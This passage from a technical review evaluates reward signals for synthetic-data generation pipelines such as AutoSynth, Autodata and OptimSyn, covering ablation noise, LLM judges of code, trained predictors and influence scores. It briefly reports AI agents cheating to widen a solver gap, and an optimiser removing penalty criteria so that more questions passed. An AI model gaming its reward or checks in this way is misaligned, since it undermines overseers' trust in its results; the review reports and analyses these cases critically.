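Bi and colleagues compared the full system with a version that writes its criteria once at the start and reuses them. They generated 100 samples with each configuration and graded them using only automated metrics.

| Task | Regenerated criteria | Fixed criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided problem solving | 3.78 | 3.54 | +0.24 |
| Lesson planning | 4.81 | 4.56 | +0.25 |
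| Contextualised problems | 4.20 | 4.39 | −0.19 |
| Concept explanation | 4.49 | 4.46 | +0.03 |

The paper reports that regeneration improved results on all four tasks, but its figures show a loss on contextualised problems. The table's caption also contradicts its row labels. According to the caption, the first column used fixed criteria, which would mean that regeneration did worse on three of the four tasks. The row labels are probably right, since the first column's scores match those of the full system elsewhere in the paper. If so, the average gain is 0.08 points, and the gain for explanations like the third-grader's is only 0.03.

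Even the larger differences may have little to do with the criteria. Every ablation is compared with the same full-system results, so a lucky or unlucky search would affect all the comparisons in the same way. The data roughly fit this pattern, since three quite different changes had almost the same effect. In lesson planning, the fixed-criteria version scored 4.56, and two versions that each dropped half of the reward scored 4.54 and 4.55. On contextualised problems, these three versions scored 4.39, 4.36 and 4.35, and all beat the full system. Repeating each search several times would show whether the full system was just lucky on one task and unlucky on the other, but Bi and colleagues report no repeats.

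Within a single search, the batches are much smaller and luck matters more. If we again assume that explanation scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of eight scores has a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two such means has a standard error of 0.25, which is as large as the biggest gain in the table. If one pipeline's explanations are 0.2 points better on average, the worse pipeline will still get the higher sample score about one time in five. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take 50 explanations from each pipeline. Adding measures would help much less, because a good explanation tends to do well on several of them.

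*Trace Evolution Bench* (2026) reports a more extreme case among agents that revise themselves using records of their earlier work. The same version of one agent scored 20.0% in one round and 42.5% in the next, which would look like a major improvement to anyone who saw only the scores.

Running the judge again on the same samples would not solve this. When Liu and colleagues had language models grade the same educational responses ten times, the scores had a variance of around 0.01, or a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues measured repeat noise of 0.095 for a single judge, compared with 1.439 between different judges. So most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of samples, criteria and judge. AutoSynth could measure part of this uncertainty with little extra work. It already writes three criteria sets per round and discards two, so grading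 the batch against all three would show how much the score depends on the choice of set.

### Criteria that change during training

Stronger evidence for changing the criteria comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have tested the idea against fixed standards. Rezaei and colleagues started with human-written criteria. At each training step, a language model compared eight pairs of answers, each pairing one from the current model with one from an earlier version, and proposed criteria for differences that the existing list did not cover. That step then used the new criteria alongside the human ones.

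This raised the result from 61.0 to 63.2 on a separate test set scored only with human-written criteria. On AlpacaEval, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. Much of this gain came with longer answers, and after a correction for length the win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%. Drawing criteria from single answers instead of pairs gave a win rate of only 48.1%. AutoSynth's method resembles the single-answer version because GPT-5 writes the criteria from only one pipeline's samples.

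In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write long research reports. For each question, they kept an initial set of criteria throughout training and added a second set that changed. After each step, they removed from the second set any criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and kept those that best separated the reports. Some of the new criteria targeted tricks the model had picked up, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve its citation score. Without the changing set, average performance on benchmarks with human-written or human-checked criteria was up to 2 points lower. A higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

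*RARE* (2026) has the cleanest test of a single revision to the criteria, on tasks involving several styles of video production. It copied a partly trained model, continued training one copy with the old criteria and the other with the revised ones, and evaluated both on fixed metrics. The copy trained with the revised criteria was ahead by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. One could test AutoSynth similarly by copying the search tree mid-search, continuing with the old criteria in one copy and new ones in the other, and having an independent judge compare the final pipelines.

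Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, are more cautious about accepting changes. They train medical models in stages and revise the criteria only between them. A typical revision would replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location", so that a passing remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. Revising criteria in response to a model's answers risks moving the standard towards what the model already does, so each change must pass two checks. It must bring the judge closer to a reference panel's verdicts on a set-aside group of answers, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement still means the same. AutoSynth has no comparable check on its new criteria.

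In one model family, freezing both the wording and the weights of the criteria lowered Fan and Yoon's results by 3.17 points on one medical benchmark and 4.40 on another. A model they trained from the start on the final criteria scored 9.04 on the first benchmark, compared with 13.02 for the model whose criteria changed during training and 10.56 for ordinary training with a fixed judge. These are single training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they suggest that criteria suited to a model's late mistakes can be a poor guide early in training. Similarly, in a pipeline search, the criteria from round 18 may be good for choosing between the finalists but too demanding to guide the first few edits.

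## Scoring the pipeline's code and prompts

The other half of AutoSynth's reward, the pipeline score, comes from Claude, which grades the new code and prompts rather than the samples. Bi and colleagues have it consider three qualities of the code and three of the prompts. The last column shows how each might go wrong in the decimetre pipeline:

| Quality | What the judge looks for | Possible fault |
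|---|---|---|
| Code clarity | Readable, documented code | Nothing shows which function checks the conversions |
| Code efficiency | Low complexity, no wasted model calls | The program sends the same check three times |
| Code robustness | Handling of errors and unusual cases | One failed model call stops the whole run |
| Prompt clarity | Unambiguous instructions | "Check the units" could mean their names or the numbers |
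| Prompt specificity | Detailed requirements | "Explain the topic" leaves out the pupil's level |
| Prompt effectiveness | Likely to produce the intended behaviour | A request for warmth will probably produce the same greeting every time |

The paper gives neither the scale of the pipeline score nor a formula for combining its parts. This matters because the score that varies more has more influence on an average. If pipeline A gets 4.3 for its samples and 3.6 for its code and prompts, while B gets 4.0 and 4.4, B has the higher average, 4.2 to 3.95, even though its samples are worse. If the pipeline score were on a ten-point scale, it could easily outweigh the sample score altogether.

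Bi and colleagues call the pipeline score a regulariser, which in machine learning usually means a term that keeps an optimiser from fitting accidental patterns in a small amount of data. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning plays a similar role. Here that data is the batch of five to ten samples, and the hope is that a well-built pipeline will still work when it has to produce a thousand.

Reading the code can reveal problems that don't appear in a batch. If a fault ruins one explanation in a hundred, a batch of ten will contain no ruined explanations 90% of the time, but the final dataset will contain about ten. A judge could also notice that the list of pupil profiles has only three entries.

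Unlike an ordinary regulariser, which can be calculated exactly, this one is the opinion of a language model, which here also wrote the code. Some of what it rewards, such as better documentation, has no effect on the data.

### Removing half of the reward

Bi and colleagues also ran the search with each score alone. The setup was the same as in their test of the criteria.

| Task | Both scores | Code and prompts only | Samples only |
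|---|---|---|---|
| Guided problem solving | 3.78 | 3.40 | 3.41 |
| Lesson planning | 4.81 | 4.54 | 4.55 |
| Contextualised problems | 4.20 | 4.36 | 4.35 |
| Concept explanation | 4.49 | 4.62 | 4.46 |
| Average | 4.32 | 4.23 | 4.19 |

Using either score alone gave almost identical results on three tasks. On concept explanation, which includes the third-grader's question, the search that scored only the pipeline's code and prompts did best.

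Bi and colleagues' explanation doesn't fit the results well. They suggest that guided problem solving and lesson planning depend more on the quality and diversity of samples, while the other two tasks benefit from well-structured pipelines that are easy to refine. If sample quality mattered most in the first two tasks, the sample score alone should have beaten the pipeline score alone, but they tied. On contextualised problems, the search without the pipeline score also beat the full reward, so good structure can't be the reason. They also defend the combined reward as protection against catastrophic failures, but the largest loss from using a single score was 0.38 points.

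The score that ignores the data did about as well as one that grades it, perhaps because Claude can recognise good prompts. But the reward may also have had little influence on the search, since the same optimiser proposes the edits in every version and the selection rule treats the top three pipelines almost alike. Bi and colleagues didn't run a search with random scores, which would test this. They also don't say whether the search without the sample score still passed the sample judge's comments to the optimiser. If it did, the data still influenced the edits.

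Alternatively, the test may have been too coarse to show a difference. AutoSynth's evaluations use ELMES, the predecessor of ELMES+. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025, *ELMES*) built it with teachers and education researchers. A language model grades each output from 1 to 5 on fixed criteria. This is a better standard than AutoSynth's changing reward, because every configuration is graded on the same criteria and education specialists helped write them. But Wei and colleagues don't report how often their judge agrees with people.

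The scores also seem to depend heavily on the setup. Wei and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 4.28 for explaining concepts and 4.13 for lesson plans, while Bi and colleagues gave what appears to be the same model 3.67 and 3.75. Different questions or a different judge could explain these gaps, which are at least as large as any in the ablation.

As with AutoSynth's own criteria, an average can hide the errors that matter most. Only one of the six ELMES measures for explanations is specifically about knowledge of the topic. Suppose a tenth of one pipeline's explanations contain a wrong conversion, and each scores 1 instead of 5 on that measure. If the other five measures don't change, the pipeline's average falls by only 0.07. That drop would look like noise in this table, although a teacher would care that a tenth of the explanations were wrong.

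So the ablation can show only roughly which search produced samples that a particular judge scored higher, and it can't show which samples teachers would prefer. In AutoSynth's main experiment, AutoSynth got slightly higher automated scores than the expert's pipeline, but human raters strongly preferred the expert's.

### What judges miss when they read code

There is more direct evidence on whether a language model can tell good code from bad by reading it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running systems that use judges to optimise prompts, including one that grades code from 1 to 5. Wahi gives three examples in which the judge was far too generous:

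- A backend service kept reserving memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash it. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming. A human expert gave it 1.
- A user-interface component subscribed to events and never unsubscribed, so memory use grew and old handlers kept firing. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.
- A utility library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive.

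In the third case, the judge counted the faulty code as a strength. A judge could easily make the same mistake when scoring a data-generation pipeline. Suppose the prompt that recomputes conversions sometimes returns an answer that the code can't read. One version of the program stops with an error, while another catches the error, treats the explanation as correct and carries on. The second version looks more robust, and a judge might well score it higher, but it puts unchecked conversions into the training data.

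Wahi chose these examples to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it is. The benchmark behind them can't establish that either, because people scored only 15 of its 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match those scores graded the rest. Still, rewording the criteria to make the judge stricter brought little improvement.

In a larger study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight language models could recognise working code. The models were given a description of what a function should do and asked whether a given function did it. They judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions without running them or seeing a correct version. The researchers then ran each function against tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the functions that failed.

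Current models are far better at finding bugs, so this error rate is out of date. But the direction of the error matters for a search, because if the judge passes broken code, fixing that code earns no extra reward.

Judging qualities other than correctness seems to be hard too. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) compared three older judges with one human annotator on 200 problems, 40 for each of five such qualities. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.25 to 0.38 when scores within one point of each other counted as matching, and 0.61 to 0.64 when scores within three points did. A search that has to choose between similar pipelines needs much finer distinctions than three points. One annotator is also a weak standard, because another person might have disagreed with that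 annotator as much as the judges did.

Judges can be stricter than human experts. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that judges of generated code comments found more errors than the experts did, often marking comments as too generic or lacking detail. In one case from *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a judge made nearly the opposite mistake, praising a code summary for covering everything when the instructions had asked for little detail. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that code judges can match human preferences on average, but that their verdicts depend on the model, task format and prompt wording.

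Judges do much better when they have something definite to compare the code with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge had to decide whether a reported security flaw matched the evidence for a known one. It agreed with two experts on 48 of 50 cases and was too strict in the other two. The researchers also checked every match it accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake. AutoSynth's pipeline judge has to decide whether a prompt will work without a record of what a working prompt looks like for the task.

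AutoSynth could test for some of the qualities on its list instead of relying on a judge's opinion. It could give the recomputing step 20 explanations with deliberately wrong conversions and count how many it misses, or draw a thousand profiles and topics and count the duplicates. Neither test needs an explanation that a person has approved. But such tests only cover faults that somebody has thought to plant or count, and they don't measure whether an explanation is likely to encourage a struggling child.

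### Predictors trained on measured results

Another way to score a program without running it is to train a model on the results of programs that have already run. *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for this approach. It contains about 600,000 pairs of a program and a question, each labelled as a success or failure. The programs come from AFlow and another optimiser, G-Designer, and answer questions about coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The labels come from running the programs and checking the results against tests or known answers.

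Their predictors are graph neural networks, which work on a diagram of the program:

1. Each model call becomes a node, and arrows show which answers feed into which later calls.
2. A text encoder turns each node's prompt into a list of numbers.
3. The network updates each node's numbers using those of the nodes that feed into it. After two rounds, a node's numbers also reflect the steps before it.
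4. The network combines all the nodes into one list, adds a similar list for the question, and calculates the probability that the program will answer it correctly.

On programs and questions like those in training, these networks predicted the result correctly 78% of the time on average. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) raised this to 80% with Agentic Predictor, which also takes in the program's complete code and prompts. The paper then compares Agentic Predictor with language models that received five worked examples but no training on the benchmark. This comparison is the closest available test of the task AutoSynth's pipeline judge performs.

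| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% |
| Agentic Predictor | 85% |

Random guessing would get 50%. The language models were also poor at ranking programs. On average, 59% of the programs that GPT-4.1 put at the top belonged there, compared with 81% for Agentic Predictor. These results give little reason to trust a language model to judge prompts and code without training it for the task, though newer models may do better, and predicting success on a single question is harder than judging whether a program is good overall.

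In *GLOW*, Guan, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue that language models read a program as a line of text, so they don't properly follow its branches or how an early mistake spreads to later steps. Their predictor, GLOW, combines a graph network with a language model trained to answer questions about graphs. Its accuracy averages 79% across the six parts of FLORA-Bench, ranging from 64% to 87%.

Another of their results suggests that the format matters less than the training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small language model, to predict success from a plain-text description of the program and the question. It averaged 77%, only slightly below GLOW and well above the much larger GPT-4.1, which Trirat and colleagues tested without training it for the task. The two studies used different samples, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the untrained models mostly lacked training on which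 programs succeed.

Predictors can get this experience only from labels. Agentic Predictor, for example, learns by minimising its average loss over the labelled runs. The loss for one run is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the program succeeded} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it failed} \end{cases}$$

where p is the predicted probability of success. For a program that succeeded, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.30, so training pushes the predictor towards the measured result. An explanation of decimetres has no measured success or failure to put into this formula. Judge scores could stand in for one, but then the predictor would learn to imitate the judge, mistakes included.

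A predictor trained on other tasks wouldn't solve the problem. When Trirat and colleagues trained theirs on programs from one optimiser and tested it on programs from the other, accuracy fell to 62% or 63%. When they tested it on a different kind of task, such as coding after training on mathematics, accuracy averaged 58%, no better than the untrained language models. Teaching a struggling child differs more from mathematics or coding than those two differ from each other.

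Having people label the results would help, but it would probably take a lot of work. A version of Agentic Predictor that had first learned from unlabelled programs still reached 73% with a tenth of the labels, but that tenth is about 46,000 labelled runs. AutoSynth produces at most 31 pipelines per search, so ranking them would take far fewer labels. Even so, having teachers rate 20 explanations from each pipeline would take up to 620 ratings, and the next task would need new ratings.

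Where labels exist, a trained predictor can guide a search fairly well. Guan and colleagues replaced actual runs in AFlow's search with the predictor GLOW, which cut the search time by 98.7%. The final programs' success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 21.7 points when the search used random scores. Trirat and colleagues found a larger loss over seven benchmarks, where the average was 84.2% with real runs, 74.4% with their predictor and 62.6% with random scores.

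Much of that loss came from HotpotQA, a set of reading questions for which they reused a predictor trained on general-knowledge questions. The search scored 69.9% there with real runs, 16.9% with random scores, and 13.4% with the predictor. On another reading benchmark, DROP, the same approach did slightly better than real runs. Without labels from the new task, they could not have known which result to expect.

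## Rewards from how other models handle the data

AutoSynth's two scores are both a judge's ratings of text, but data can be rated highly without improving the student model it is meant to train. If the student already explains decimetres well, training it on another thousand good explanations will improve it very little. Several systems from 2026 therefore base the reward on how other models answer the data, or on how training on it would change them.

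### Autodata's two solvers

Kulikov and colleagues built Autodata around the difference between two models. The weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, is also the student they later train. The strong solver, Qwen3.5-397B, has about a hundred times as many parameters. For each computer science paper, an agent runs the following loop:

1. A challenger model reads the paper and writes some background, a question, a reference answer and a criteria set with 10 to 15 weighted items.
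2. A verifier rejects the question if the background gives away the answer or if the question only tests recall.
3. The weak solver answers three times without seeing the paper, and a judge grades each answer against the criteria set.
4. If the weak solver scores low enough, the strong solver also answers three times, and the judge grades those answers.
5. The agent keeps the question if the scores meet its thresholds. Otherwise it tells the challenger what went wrong and asks for a new question from a different angle.

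A question passes if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages less than 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.20. A weak average of 0.45 and a strong average of 0.75 would pass, but 0.10 and 0.40 would fail despite the larger relative difference, because a question that even the strong solver answers badly may be unclear or have unreasonable criteria. The agent's prompt, reproduced in the paper's appendix, has looser limits. The weak solver can average up to 0.65, with no single answer scoring zero or above 0.75, and the strong solver can average from 0.60 to just under 0.95.

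This reward still depends on a judge, but the judge grades answers to the question instead of rating how good the question looks. One model, Kimi-K2.6, is the agent, the challenger and the judge.

The loop took 6.6 rounds on average to produce an accepted question. Of the failed rounds, 80% failed because the question was too easy for the weak solver, and 13% because the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 accepted questions, of which 1,300 passed a final quality check.

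Kulikov and colleagues also applied the method to legal questions. The table compares Autodata's questions with ones the challenger wrote in a single attempt.

| | Computer science, single attempt | Computer science, Autodata | Law, single attempt | Law, Autodata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |

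### Why a wider gap helped in one field and a narrower one in the other

The wider gap in computer science is expected, since the loop selects questions for having one. Such questions might be better for training because they leave the weak solver more marks that it could learn to earn. On the single-attempt questions, the weak solver already earned two thirds of the marks, and the strong solver earned hardly any more. Both missed most of the remaining marks, so it's doubtful that better reasoning would have earned them. On Autodata's questions, the weak solver missed more than half the marks, and the strong solver earned many of those.

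The challenger's first attempts at legal questions already had a large gap, and most would have passed the computer science thresholds. But on many of them, four or five of the weak solver's five answers scored zero. Such questions give GRPO little or no training signal, because it learns from differences in score between answers to the same question.

For law, Kulikov and colleagues therefore dropped the fixed thresholds. They instead used a judge to assess, from the scores of five answers by the weak solver and three by the strong solver, whether a question would give GRPO a useful signal. The standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on a question rose from 7.9 to 12.6 points out of 100. The gap between the two solvers' average scores shrank because the weak solver's average rose while the strong solver's barely changed.

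*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) calls the lack of differences the "zero advantage trap". Its system keeps only synthetic problems that are moderately difficult for the model it will train. It also discards problems that the weakest student solves too often, because otherwise the model that writes the problems tends to produce easy paraphrases.

A question can have a gap between the strong and weak solvers' scores, a spread in the weak solver's scores across attempts, or both. The gap suggests that there is something to learn, and the spread suggests that the weak solver can start learning from its own attempts.

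### What the students learned

Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver with GRPO on equal numbers of questions from each source. These were the results:

| Test | Before training | After single-attempt questions | After Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, single-attempt questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, Autodata questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
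| Law, graded by Kimi-K2.6 | 0.245 | 0.343 | 0.393 |
| Law, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
| Science, Principia benchmark | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.5% |

In computer science, training on Autodata's questions gave better results even on a test made of single-attempt questions. But the challenger wrote the questions in both tests, and Kimi-K2.6 both graded the answers and supplied the training reward, so the student may partly have learned to write the kind of answer Kimi-K2.6 scores highly.

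The legal result is better evidence because it comes from PRBench, an outside benchmark with criteria written by experts, and because the advantage was slightly larger when GPT-5 regraded the same answers. GPT-5 also graded the trained student above the strong solver, which scored 0.404 without this training.

Part of the advantage may still come from a closer match to the test. The judge's prompt in the legal loop named PRBench as the target, and accepted questions averaged 900 characters, closer to PRBench's short prompts than the 1,569-character average for single attempts. The comparison set was also drawn at random from 5,700 single-attempt questions. Picking the questions on which the weak solver's scores varied most would have given a better signal with less compute, but Kulikov and colleagues don't report trying this.

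The science experiment used 9,000 problems from each source, with answers that a judge could compare with a reference. A problem passed if the weak solver failed at least three of four attempts and the strong solver succeeded in at least three of four. On the outside Principia benchmark, Autodata's problems raised accuracy by 1.04 percentage points, compared with 0.67 for the existing problems.

Some of the improvement came from shorter reasoning. The untrained student often reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, or word pieces, before finishing an answer. On held-out Autodata problems, 945 answers changed from wrong to right after training on Autodata's questions. In 55% of these cases the untrained student had run out of tokens, and in 41% neither answer had been cut off. For the existing problems, 48% of the changes were due to cut-offs. Finishing more answers is an improvement, but it doesn't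 require better scientific reasoning. On the Principia benchmark, the share of cut-off answers fell from 17.1% to 1.9%, yet accuracy rose by only about a point.

### Rewriting the agent's prompts

Autodata's main loop improves one question at a time. Kulikov and colleagues added an outer loop that improves the agent's instructions, which is closer to AutoSynth's search. The outer loop keeps a population of prompt versions and picks one to edit with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1). A version that scores 0.8 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.7. Under AutoSynth's rule, it would be only 1.14 times as likely.

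One model reads records of failed attempts and diagnoses what went wrong, and a coding agent then edits the prompts. The new version joins the population only if it scores higher than its parent on validation papers. The score is the share of generated questions that separate the two solvers, under limits close to those in the appendix prompt. Over 233 rounds, 126 of which produced an accepted edit, this share rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

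An earlier post by Kulikov and colleagues reports 12.8% and 42.4% for what appears to be the same search, with the same numbers of rounds and accepted edits. The direction is the same, but the percentages evidently depend heavily on how they measured them.

A higher pass rate also doesn't show that the data became more useful. Kulikov and colleagues don't report training a student model on questions from the improved agent. Some of the edits changed the grading more than the questions. The optimiser removed all criteria that deducted marks, because they had lowered the strong solver's scores without separating the solvers better. It also enforced a stricter file format to prevent errors in reading the criteria. Both changes can raise the pass rate even if the questions stay the same.

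Another edit gave the challenger the rule that a question is too easy if someone could answer it without reading the paper. Since neither solver sees the paper, following this rule too literally would favour questions about details that reasoning could not recover. The strong solver's minimum score gives some protection, but Kulikov and colleagues found questions in their computer science data that depended too heavily on particular experimental numbers. They also found that agents had cheated to widen the gap.

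### OptimSyn's influence score

The gap between solvers is indirect evidence, because a student could fail a question today and still gain nothing useful from training on it. *Optimsyn* estimates the effect of training more directly. Its system, OptimSyn, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to write a criteria set for each source document. A larger model, which stays fixed, then follows those criteria to write one question and answer. The reward for the criteria writer is

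$$R = V \cdot I - \lambda(1-V)$$

where V is 1 if the pair passes automatic checks for format, triviality and safety, and 0 if it fails. I is the pair's estimated influence on the student, and λ is 0.1. A pair that passes earns its influence score, and a pair that fails gets −0.1.

The influence score uses gradients. An example's gradient lists how the student's loss on that example would change if each parameter increased slightly. The loss is lower when the student gives the stored answer a higher probability, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient. For a small training step on a synthetic pair, the loss on a validation example z′ becomes approximately

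$$\ell(z';\theta-\eta g) \approx \ell(z';\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta),\, g\rangle$$

where θ is the student's parameters, g is the synthetic pair's gradient and η is the step size. The term in angle brackets multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a student has only two parameters, and the gradient of its loss on an approved explanation of decimetres is (3, 4). Pair A has a gradient of (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 24, so one training step on pair A with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the approved explanation by about 0.24. Pair B has a gradient of (4, −3), which gives a sum of 0, so training on it doesn't help with the approved explanation, even if the pair is well written. Training on a pair with a gradient of (−3, −4) would raise the loss on the approved explanation.

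OptimSyn divides out the length of each gradient and keeps only the angle between them, which gives 0.96 for A and 0 for B. It adds up these values over saved versions of the student:

$$I(z,z') = \sum_i \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

Here z is the synthetic pair, θ_i is a saved version of the student, and η̄_i is the average step size in that phase of training. Γ replaces the plain gradient with the step that Adam would take. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts each parameter's step using earlier gradients.

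This adjustment can matter a great deal. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained text generators with similar rewards. The generators failed when the reward was calculated for plain gradient steps and succeeded when it was calculated for Adam, even in experiments where the calculation covered only one training step.

### Influence compared with quality ratings

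*Optimsyn* includes a rare direct comparison between a usefulness reward and rewards based on how good the data looks. It kept the setup the same and changed only the feedback used to optimise the criteria and select the samples. Averaged over its six medical benchmarks, the student's scores were:

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 45.3 |
| Similarity to educational web text | 47.8 |
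| A language model's comparisons of style, expertise, factuality and educational value | 48.5 |
| Combined ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness | 50.1 |
| Influence | 53.4 |

The quality ratings helped, but influence helped more. In a separate test, students were trained on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs. The subsets' influence scores accounted for 57% of the variation in accuracy at the smaller size and 54% at the larger, so they are a useful but incomplete guide.

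OptimSyn's results were more mixed against datasets that other researchers had built. In the humanities, its student beat the students trained on nine such datasets on three of six benchmarks. In medicine, where the comparison covered five datasets, its student was best on one benchmark and tied for best on another.

The comparison with quality ratings is also unequal, because influence requires a validation set with correct answers. For medicine, this was the 1,273-question test set of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that is also one of the six benchmarks. The questions weren't in the training data, but their gradients determined which data to reward. Without MedQA, influence still averages 52.3 against 49.7 for the best quality rating, so the overlap doesn't explain the whole advantage.

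The size of the validation set mattered more. With 100 randomly chosen labelled questions, the average was 46.7, below the 48.5 from the language model's comparisons. It rose to 50.1 with 500 questions and 53.3 with 800. A set of 100 questions chosen to cover many skills reached 50.5, but the researchers picked them from the full collection.

Using OptimSyn for the third-grader's explanations would bring back the cold-start problem that AutoSynth tries to avoid, because teachers would have to write or approve the validation explanations. The score would also favour data that makes those explanations more probable. If the approved explanation uses a ruler, data that teaches the student to use a ribbon might score low.

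### Using a teacher model instead of a validation set

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, avoid both the validation set and the judge by using a teacher model. Their method is for on-policy distillation, in which a student answers a question and training moves its probabilities for each next word closer to the teacher's. The training data consists only of questions, so the reward has to identify questions that expose something the teacher can correct. At position t in the student's answer, the score is

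$$s_t = \min\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}},\,1\right)\omega_t$$

where δ_t measures how much the two models disagree about the next word, δ_ref is a fixed scale, and ω_t is the probability the teacher gives to the words the student considers most likely.

Suppose the student is about to write that a decimetre has 1,000 millimetres, while the teacher gives 100 a much higher probability than 1,000. If 100 is among the student's likely choices, ω_t might be 0.9 and the score would be high. If the teacher instead gives a high probability to a word that the student is very unlikely to choose, ω_t might be 0.1. The score would then be low, even though the disagreement is just as large, because this form of training adjusts only the student's likely choices. The full reward adds up these scores, with adjustments that discourage long answers and repetitive questions.

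On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised a small student's average from 25.7 to 46.2. Training on a bank of real questions reached 43.0, and training on synthetic questions written without the reward reached 41.1. Sun and colleagues call the score a surrogate for learning value, not a direct estimate of improvement. The score also depends on the match between teacher and student. With a stronger teacher, the same coding student averaged 35.7 after training instead of 39.6.

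For the decimetre task, a teacher model would be easier to find than 800 approved explanations. But the reward would penalize the student for every disagreement with the teacher, even when the student's explanation was clearer.

### From looking good to being useful

The most direct test of the data's usefulness is to train a student model on it and see whether the model improves. Thrush and colleagues point out that this gives only one reward per training run, so it could take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

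*CompassPlay* (2026) measured compute use on a smaller scale by reimplementing SOAR, which trains a copy of the student on each group of generated problems and rewards the group for the copy's improvement. Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay's own method, which compares gradients, took 95. SOAR's rewards were also coarse, since the 256 problems in each step received only two to four distinct values.

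The same paper explains why difficulty doesn't fully measure usefulness. A student might solve half the problems in each of two sets, one about geometry and one about sorting lists, when only one of these skills matters for the intended use. A reward based on success rates would score both sets the same, and Autodata's gap has the same limitation. *CompassPlay* used 32 mathematics problems with known solutions to indicate the desired direction. Average coding accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% for a reward based on difficulty alone. But in a theorem-proving experiment where the problem writer could see the reference theorem, 96% of its eligible problems were near-copies of that theorem by the 75th iteration.

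The rewards can be arranged by how closely they measure actual improvement, starting with the least direct:

| Reward | What a high score indicates | What it requires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's opinion | The data looks good | A task description and criteria, which a model can write | A few model calls per sample |
| Gap between solvers | A stronger model answers better | Two solvers and a judge; Autodata also uses source documents | Three to eight answers per tested question, over several rounds |
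| Teacher's disagreement | A teacher could correct the student's next words | A suitable teacher whose word probabilities are available | One student answer per question, which the teacher also processes |
| Influence | A small training step should help on known examples | Reference answers: 32 in CompassPlay, up to 1,273 in OptimSyn | Gradients for each sample; about 10 hours on eight H200 GPUs for 20,000 samples in OptimSyn |
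| Trial training | A trained copy actually improved | Reference problems and a way to score answers | Repeated training runs; 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps of SOAR |

Moving down the table generally requires more information about the desired result, and the usefulness of data always depends on that result. Thrush and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding paraphrases of Wikipedia articles for their effect on a small model's parameters. Training on the paraphrases produced a scannable QR code in part of the model's parameters, which made them extremely useful by the reward's standard.

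Trial training wouldn't remove the need for judgement in the decimetre task either. A developer could train one student model on each pipeline's output, but would then have to decide which model explains decimetres better to a struggling child. That decision would again need teachers or a language-model judge, except for checking the conversions.

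## When related models generate, grade and set the criteria

Most of these rewards depend on a language model's verdict, and the same model has often helped to make the thing it grades. This is called circularity, but the word covers three separate problems:

- The judge grades its own output. If GPT-5 has learned a wrong conversion, it can write the mistake into an explanation and then give that explanation a high grade.
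- The judge writes the criteria it grades by. If they don't ask whether the child could now do a conversion alone, no grade will reflect that, even if another model takes over the grading.
- The final test uses a judge with the same preferences as the reward. If both favour cheerful explanations, a high final score shows that the search found cheerful explanations, not that they teach well.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. The practitioners in Santillán Cooper and colleagues' user studies also worried about compounded bias, where each stage of a pipeline adds to the bias of the stage before.

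### Which model does what

| Role | AutoSynth | Autodata, computer science |
|---|---|---|
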